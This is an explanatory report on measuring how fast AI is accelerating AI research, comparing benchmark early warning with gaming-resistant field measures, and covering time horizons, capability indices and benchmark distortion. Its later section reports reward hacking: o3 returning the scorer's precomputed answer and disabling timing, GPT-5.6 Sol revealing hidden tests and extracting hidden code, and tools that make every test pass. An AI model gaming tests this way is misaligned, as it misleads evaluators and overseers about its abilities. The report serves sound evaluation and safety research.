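# Early warning versus resistance to gaming in measures of AI-driven AI research

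## What the indicators are for and what is wanted of them

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. It could be self-reinforcing, since better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. A takeoff is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress much faster than before. Companies and governments want to know in advance whether a takeoff is coming, or at least to notice once it has begun, and they need indicators to do so.

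Most candidate indicators are either public benchmarks or field measures. A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers know and can run themselves. Field measures, such as productivity trials, staff surveys, time records and compute records, measure real research work. Benchmark scores tend to move early, but developers can train towards them. Field measures are harder to game, but they come late and outsiders rarely see them.

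Some acceleration has already happened. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

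### What AI can take over, and why the pace matters

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages. The first is generating and ranking ideas. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. The second stage is designing experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. The third is running them, which can be trivial or can mean spreading a large training run over many machines and watching for signs of failure. The fourth is analysis, where AI systems already draw charts and pick out patterns across runs. AI may do a small part of the work in any stage, or teams of AI systems may carry out all four.

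Measurement is strongest for engineering tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It ranks research tasks from engineering, through experiments and ideation, up to strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for ideation or strategy, and they warn that data on these higher-level tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.

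A faster pace would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but safety research, workers and governments might not keep up. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. Displaced workers need time to retrain, and governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it.

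Automating AI research could improve or weaken oversight. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and more experiments per day for people to review, while people lose the hands-on knowledge that helps them spot errors. But AI systems also leave extensive logs, and automation frees researchers' time for checking, though a company may spend that time on capabilities instead. Toner and colleagues add that if the best models stay internal, people outside the company could see few effects of an enormous acceleration until the resulting systems start operating in the world.

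The indicators inform several decisions. A company has to judge whether its human reviewers are keeping up with AI-written work, and whether to move staff and compute into safety research. A government has to decide what companies must report.

### The causal chain

Automation changes the pace of AI progress through a series of steps:

capability on tasks → adoption by researchers → uplift → pace of progress → stronger models

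Uplift is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in a baseline period before AI contributed much. Stronger models then bring new capabilities and the chain starts again, though some of the effect can be lost at each step.

Benchmark results can overstate how much useful work AI systems can do. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes with which recent AI agents passed SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a wider gap in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark results were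 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability score, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

Adoption is not a direct measure of uplift either. Anthropic reported in its essay *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to the figure, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The uplift an individual researcher gets from coding agents came out above 2 in every model, a lower bound well short of the eightfold increase in code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

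Intuition is least reliable in the step from uplift to pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms and architectures. The growth rates of the two factors therefore add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate *c*, and multipliers used to grow at rate *m*, then doubling the total growth rate requires multipliers to grow at 2(*c* + *m*) − *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. Cotra estimates this factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

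Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, output varies with the square root of each, so the uplift to labour has to be the square of the speed-up in multipliers, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is nearer 10, with wide uncertainty. Under the same assumptions, a company that doubled the speed of every researcher would see multipliers grow about 1.4 times as fast, and its models improve only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast overall.

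Even when the pace of progress clearly changes, the cause remains uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a shift towards reinforcement learning, so the speed-up is not in itself evidence of automation. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

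An indicator from the start of the chain therefore gives the most warning, but whoever acts on it has to guess at every later step. An indicator from the end requires little guessing but leaves little time to act. In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether using the new model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR ran five test tasks during ten business days of access. Such tasks bear on what the model could do next, but finding out what has already happened requires evidence from inside the company.

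### Lead time, lag, resistance and visibility

Lead time is the time between an indicator's warning and the event it warns of, so it depends on the event. A measured doubling of the pace of progress comes too late to warn of the doubling itself, but it may come well before a takeoff.

Lag is the time between a change in the world and the moment an indicator shows it to those who must act. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, a lag of sixteen weeks. A measure with a long lead time can also lag. Companies usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model (Mogensen and Stockton, *Beyond benchmarks*), and they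 may have used it internally for some time before then.

Resistance to optimization is how hard it is to move an indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. Gaming means doing so deliberately, but an indicator can also move this way by accident, as when test questions leak into training data and raise scores. Field measures are also vulnerable. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code, and at a company that did, the count would soon become less informative.

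A measure also has to reach people outside the company that produces it. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and rate how sensitive the information behind each one is. Benchmark results and staff surveys rank low in sensitivity, while data on AI's part in major decisions ranks high. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone with data only on public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, an argument that the unreleased models made untenable.

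The table rates six kinds of indicator on these qualities. The ratings are rough, and individual measures within a row can differ a good deal.

| Indicator | Place in the chain | Lead time and lag | Resistance to optimization | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Capability | Longest lead; lag depends on when the company publishes | Low | High for released models |
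| Capability indices | Capability, pooled over many tests | Long lead; similar lag | Low to medium: a developer must move many tests at once | High for public indices, low for company versions |
| Trials of work with and without AI | Uplift | Short lead; long lag, since trials take time to run | High | Medium: depends on who runs the trial |
| Staff surveys | Adoption and uplift | Short lead; little lag | Low to medium: answers are opinions | Medium: companies choose what to publish |
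| Operational records | Adoption, and indirectly uplift | Short lead; little lag inside the company, much outside | Medium: low for merged code, higher for time and compute records | Low |
| Overall pace of progress | Pace | No lead on the speed-up itself, some on a takeoff; long lag | Medium: no better than the index behind it | Partial: public models only |

The pace of progress, in the last row, can be distorted even though it comes at the end of the chain, because it is usually measured as the slope of a capability index, which consists of benchmark scores. The main published evidence in METR's assessment was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, as Lorica notes, and fell to 1.4 once METR included models from other companies. The baseline for the doubling also matters. Cotra gives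 it as the twelve months before October 2025, and Mowshowitz as March 2024 to October 2025.

Surveys are weak indicators mostly for reasons other than gaming. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used its model, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own experience that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

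### Where people disagree

People in this debate disagree about which kind of evidence should count most when a company or a government has to act, though none of them thinks a single number is enough.

The case for anchoring on tests is that they can give early warning. Capabilities precede adoption, as Toner and colleagues put it, so a test can detect a dangerous ability before anyone has used it at scale. Signs from inside companies come later. Hiring patterns, for instance, might change only after AI systems had already sidelined the human staff. Tests are also repeatable, and outsiders can run many of them on released models. But tests become less useful as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks had reached saturation, where models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues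 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Cotra, who works at METR, would rely mainly on measures of real research. In an interview that Mogensen and Stockton summarise, Cotra says that benchmarks are clean and contained while real work is messy, and wants some real-world measure before anyone raises the alarm. For Cotra, the ultimate measure is "observed productivity", above all inside the leading AI companies. Cotra would also track how many code changes AI systems both write and review with little human involvement, and how much decision-making authority companies give them. Cotra still sees a use for tests, and wants companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a product to launch.

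The value of early warning depends largely on how quickly AI-driven research speeds up AI progress. If bottlenecks hold progress back, a field measure that lags by half a year is still timely enough to be useful, and a false alarm from a benchmark is the more likely mistake. If each round of stronger models shortens the next, a half-year lag may use up most of the available warning time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which favours early measures, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. New data may not settle the question, because participants in the 2025 workshop could fit almost any observation to their own view. For example, one participant might see a lasting bottleneck where another saw a tooling problem that would soon disappear and allow a burst of growth.

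Others want to use both kinds of evidence together. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that different metrics make up for each other's weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes dashboards that combine the share of research-engineering tasks AI agents complete, companies' evaluations against their own risk thresholds and, where feasible, data on how widely companies deploy agents in critical work. Users of a dashboard would still have to decide which measures to give more weight when test scores jump and field measures stay flat.

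## How public benchmarks give early warning

To get a warning from a benchmark, evaluators choose tasks that resemble AI research, time people on them, run AI agents on the same tasks and score the results. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps. The evaluators then fit a trend to successive models' scores and extrapolate it to a level of concern, the point by which a company or government would want safeguards in place.

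### Comparing agents with human researchers

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), which METR released in 2024, compares humans and AI on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. One is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to work out from small experiments how best to set up a much larger training run. Every participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution and a machine with one to six H100 processors, and can check the score while working.

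The human data consist of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's strong reference solution in 24%. The tasks were therefore feasible but left plenty of room for higher scores.

The comparison depended heavily on time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Testing only at two hours would therefore have suggested that AI was already well ahead. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, including kernels that beat those of all nine experts who tried the same problem.

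Wijk and colleagues concluded only that agents probably cannot automate experts' work if they do much worse than the experts with the same resources. Good scores do not show that agents can automate it, because the problems are smaller than real research, with clearer goals and faster feedback. RE-Bench was therefore most useful for ruling out the danger, and only while agents trailed experts. The models in the study, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now two years old.

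### The time horizon

METR later included RE-Bench in a larger suite of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and expressed all the results in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as two hours long. Where METR had no reliable times, it used estimates.

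Each agent then makes six independent runs at every task, about a thousand in all. Staff check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted probability of success is one half. Predicted success falls as tasks get longer, and each doubling of length changes the exponent by the same amount. The 80% horizon is *h* × 2^(−1.39/*β*), so with an invented steepness of 0.6 it would be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

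An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knew the code could do the same work sooner, so a 160-hour horizon would fall short of a month's work by an experienced researcher.

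### From a trend to a date

In METR's first results, published in 2025, horizons had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling about every seven months. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to a level of concern *L* and solving for *t* gives the time left:

time left = *D* × log₂(*L* / *H*)

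Suppose a company decides it must have new safeguards before models reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month. The current horizon is 16 hours and the doubling time is 105 days. The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings, or about 349 days.

The 160-hour threshold is invented, and the 16-hour horizon is illustrative. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026, and models have since passed that level. The 105-day doubling time is close to the latest figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that METR's November update put the frontier at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, models would reach 160 hours in two doublings, or about 220 days.

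The doubling time has fallen from about 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The table shows how long a tenfold increase would take at each pace.

| Doubling time | Period | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Historical average, as of August 2025 | 698 days |
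| 185 days | 2024 | 615 days |
| 135 days | January to August 2025 | 448 days |
| 110 days | November 2026 update | 365 days |
| 105 days | Worked example | 349 days |

An error in the doubling time changes the estimated time left proportionally. An error in the current horizon matters less because the estimate depends on the horizon's logarithm, so overstating the horizon by a factor of two shortens the estimate by only one doubling time. But errors in the horizon can be large. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's March 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At 105 days per doubling, the time left before the horizon reaches 160 hours would be 392 days on the central estimate and 134 to 516 days across the interval.

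The formula also holds the doubling time fixed, which is least plausible when AI is speeding up AI research. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the 349 days in the example would shrink to about 274. Forecasters have already underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, and by early March Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. If the frontier was at about a working week in November, it had reached the upper end of Cotra's range.

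### Joining many tests into one index

Any single benchmark gives useful readings for only part of this climb. A saturated test cannot separate strong models, and a test that is too hard gives weak and very weak models the same 0%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that models now pass through the useful range between these extremes so quickly that a single test cannot show whether progress is speeding up. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores rose from 43.9% to about 90%, and the practical ceiling is near 93% because some questions are faulty.

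A capability index gets round saturation by fitting many tests at once. Ho and colleagues give every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predict the score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)))

The curve has a similar form to the time-horizon curve, but the fit estimates how hard each test is, so nobody has to time people on the tests. The evaluators start from a table of scores with many gaps, since few models have taken every test. They then search for the model capabilities, test difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together.

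An invented example shows why the series continues when a test saturates. Test A has a difficulty of 140 and test B 160, and both have a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 165 | 99% | 73% |
| 175 | 99.9% | 95% |

Test A can no longer separate the models at 165 and 175, but test B can. The model at 150 gets an informative score on both tests, and evaluators can use models like it to work out how much harder B is than A. They can keep extending the scale this way as long as each new test overlaps with an older one.

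If the index rises steadily, the time left before it reaches the level of concern is the number of points remaining divided by the yearly gain. Choosing that level is difficult because index points, unlike hours of human work, have no meaning outside the test. Someone still has to decide what a score of 175 implies for AI research.

A single overall score can also hide the field that matters most. Epoch AI's index gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee found the order reversed on software engineering alone, with 164 for Astra and 167 for Fable. A company worried about automated research would probably care more about the software score. Progress also varies by field. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where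 a computer can check the answer. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that it ran without external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change.

### Long and open-ended tasks

Adding harder tests gets expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, which many academics found shocking in 2024. Human baselines for long software tasks cost more. At an assumed $100 an hour, having two people attempt each of thirty 160-hour tasks would cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Each attempt would also take a month of full-time work, while the horizon doubles every three and a half months.

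METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the newly expanded task suite as nearly saturated. Cotra explains that the suite had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those were more often guessed than measured. As a result, the estimates for the best models were the least certain.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to the suite that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as open-ended tasks in which success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models did poorly on two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored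 and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models also improved on these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But an evaluator cannot calculate a doubling time from two such ratings, because they rank the models without measuring the distance between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the same objection to benchmark scores in general: a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. The time horizon partly avoids this problem because its unit is human time, but nobody has a comparable unit for the quality of a research idea. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to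 establish.

This weakens the warning where it is most needed, because a company would need to see a trend in AI's research judgment to know when AI could choose experiments in addition to coding them.

### Test scores and real work

A benchmark can also mislead about the engineering itself, because an automatic score leaves out much of what people want from a piece of work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test in which METR gave an agent some real software tasks from a productivity trial with experienced open-source developers. The agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. The sample was small and agents have improved since, though METR's later finding on SWE-bench Verified supports the same conclusion.

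For a broader comparison, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the points in the grading scheme. They were also within two points of each other on Epoch's index, so the two models performed about equally on both measures.

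A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successors to the two earlier models. These two again roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch's work Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan to have models grade the open-ended tasks.

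Epoch's tasks are a narrow sample from one small organisation, graded by its own staff, and much of its work differs from training frontier models. But a gap of 17 points between models with nearly equal index scores means the index left out something that mattered for this work. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why scores and usefulness diverge. Test designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match human performance, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes also train models to do well on the tests, but the other causes would remain if they stopped.

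### When the level is uncertain but the trend is clear

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that a warning does not require an exact level. If every horizon on the chart is too high by the same factor, correcting them shifts all the points down equally on a logarithmic scale, which leaves the slope, and so the doubling time, unchanged. In the worked example, a company that had set its level of concern at ten times the current horizon would still have 349 days, whatever the factor.

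Errors in the human times do little to weaken the reply. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by 126 days, while a 10% error in the doubling time shifts it by 35 days.

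But the reply works only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different distortion in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. As the time a task takes humans increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, the task hardly gets harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past this flat stretch, which is reassuring, but there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among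 week-long and month-long tasks, where data are scarce.

The gap between tests and real work is a more serious problem for the reply. Suppose that the level of concern is 160 hours of real research work, and that horizons on real work are shorter than test horizons by a constant factor of 33, the ratio Naam calculated for OpenAI at 80% success. Models would then need about five more doublings, and the 349 days would become roughly 880. The trend could still be used to predict a date, but only if the factor were known.

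Naam argues that the factor is growing. Between June and October 2026, the horizon that OpenAI measured on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot establish that the factor is growing, but if the pattern continues, the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early by an increasing margin. Naam also considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would sharply lower an 80% horizon, however good the model was.

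The choice of success rate also matters. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. But early in 2026, readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower pace while the 50% horizon kept growing faster. One reader added that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. A company that could hand research over only to reliable agents would have had more time by the 80% figures.

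A takeoff would change the slope of the trend, but the measurements are too noisy to reveal such a change quickly. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the trend is clear over several years but disappears over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the confidence intervals for their time horizons overlap substantially. At the current pace, time horizons double more than four times in fifteen months.

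## How optimization distorts benchmark scores

Developers try to raise benchmark scores, and a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with research ability. Test questions can leak into training data, or developers can train on similar tasks. The model may exploit flaws in the scoring program. Developers can also tune the agent software to the test, or publish only their good results. Small samples and unrepresentative tasks also make scores unreliable, even when nobody is trying to raise them.

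### The theory of targets

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. People now apply this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, all of which apply to benchmarks.

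In the regressional variant, which is the mildest, selecting the model with the highest score also tends to select for luck. If real ability and random error vary equally across models, only about half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. In the extremal variant, a score that tracks skill among middling models may stop doing so near the top of the test. In the causal variant, a method such as memorising answers raises the score without changing the underlying ability. In the adversarial variant, someone who knows the measure exploits it for their own ends.

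Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed a related problem, in which an employer can measure only one of a worker's two tasks. Suppose that an hour on either task takes the same effort, and that the worker would do some of both for a fixed wage. A bonus for the measured task makes each hour on it worth more to the worker, who then drops the other task. If both tasks matter enough, the employer does better by paying no bonus. An AI developer with limited staff and compute faces a similar choice between coding, which a program can score, and research judgment, which is expensive to score.

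### Leaked questions and practice on similar ones

The problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, come from open-source projects whose code and release notes are widely available online. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

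OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement never clearly asked for. The model's reasoning named the parameter and the software version that introduced it. The benchmark has 500 problems, so those 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best score had risen only 6 points over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31 solutions, but it could raise a score by as much as those six months of apparent progress did.

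The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. A model without inside knowledge that failed all of these flawed problems could score at most about 84%. As models approached that ceiling, further gains depended increasingly on what they had memorized.

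Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test rather than the test itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's suite contained only 14 tasks. Public descriptions reveal their likely topics, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer could buy practice material on those topics, and one or two extra successes would raise the horizon significantly. Failing a few tasks could also lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its fitted horizon was under an hour because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours.

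The post includes no measurement of a developer doing this, and its author thinks developers probably have other reasons to train on such tasks. OpenAI, for example, had openly targeted these skills in its Codex coding models. METR staff disputed part of the argument in their replies, and one showed that the exponential trend holds when the fitted curve is changed. But a co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into time horizons.

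### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel. Its code instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. The code also disabled a step that the program needed to time the work properly.

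METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, which supplies most of the longer tasks in METR's suite, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did it in every run. One likely reason for the higher rate is that RE-Bench let the model see the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran with different agent software. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

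People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a way comparable to the agents. The human times used to calculate the time horizon are therefore largely free of this distortion, but any cheating by agents that METR fails to detect still distorts their results. METR compared two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model. Together the methods found five cases, but only two of these were found by both, so there may be others that neither found.

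The problem had become much larger by June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to a July 2026 eWEEK article, Sol sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer.

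METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several long tasks, and R&D World reports an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Counting a run as a failure underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overestimates that ability if it could not.

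Many benchmarks can be exploited this way. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that searches benchmarks for flaws and tried it on ten popular tests of AI agents. It found working exploits for all ten and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. A common flaw is that the agent's code and the scoring program run in the same environment, so the agent can alter the results. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made every test report a pass.

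Those exploits were demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues also cite a published score that was affected. IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but roughly a quarter of its correct answers came from looking up the original fix in the project's history. Counting those answers as failures would reduce the score to about 61%. Better benchmark design can prevent many of these exploits. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

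### Agent software and selective reporting

The same model can score very differently depending on the software around it. CodeSOTA's *Is SWE-bench Verified Contaminated?* cites a model that scored 81% on the benchmark with agent software and 69% without it. Outside coding, eWEEK describes an office-work system that outscored its underlying model by 11 points on a spreadsheet test and by about 15 points on a test of general assistants. The surrounding software and extra specialist models accounted for most of the gain.

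Such a gain is real if researchers use the same software in their own work. It distorts the score when developers tune the software by trial and error on the test tasks, because some changes will help only on those tasks. We cannot tell from the 12-point gap at CodeSOTA how much of it came from such tuning. METR limits the problem in its own evaluations by choosing and tuning the agent software on a small set of development tasks, then measuring the horizon on a separate, larger set.

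Selective reporting can raise a published score even if every result is measured honestly. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on the same 500 problems, and each version has a true success rate of 80%. If each answer is an independent draw, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, so publishing only that one adds nearly 3 points. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it would account for almost half of the six-month gain on SWE-bench Verified.

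The best-documented case concerns chat models, so it is only indirect evidence about coding. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Outsiders who see only the winning entry cannot correct for the number of attempts.

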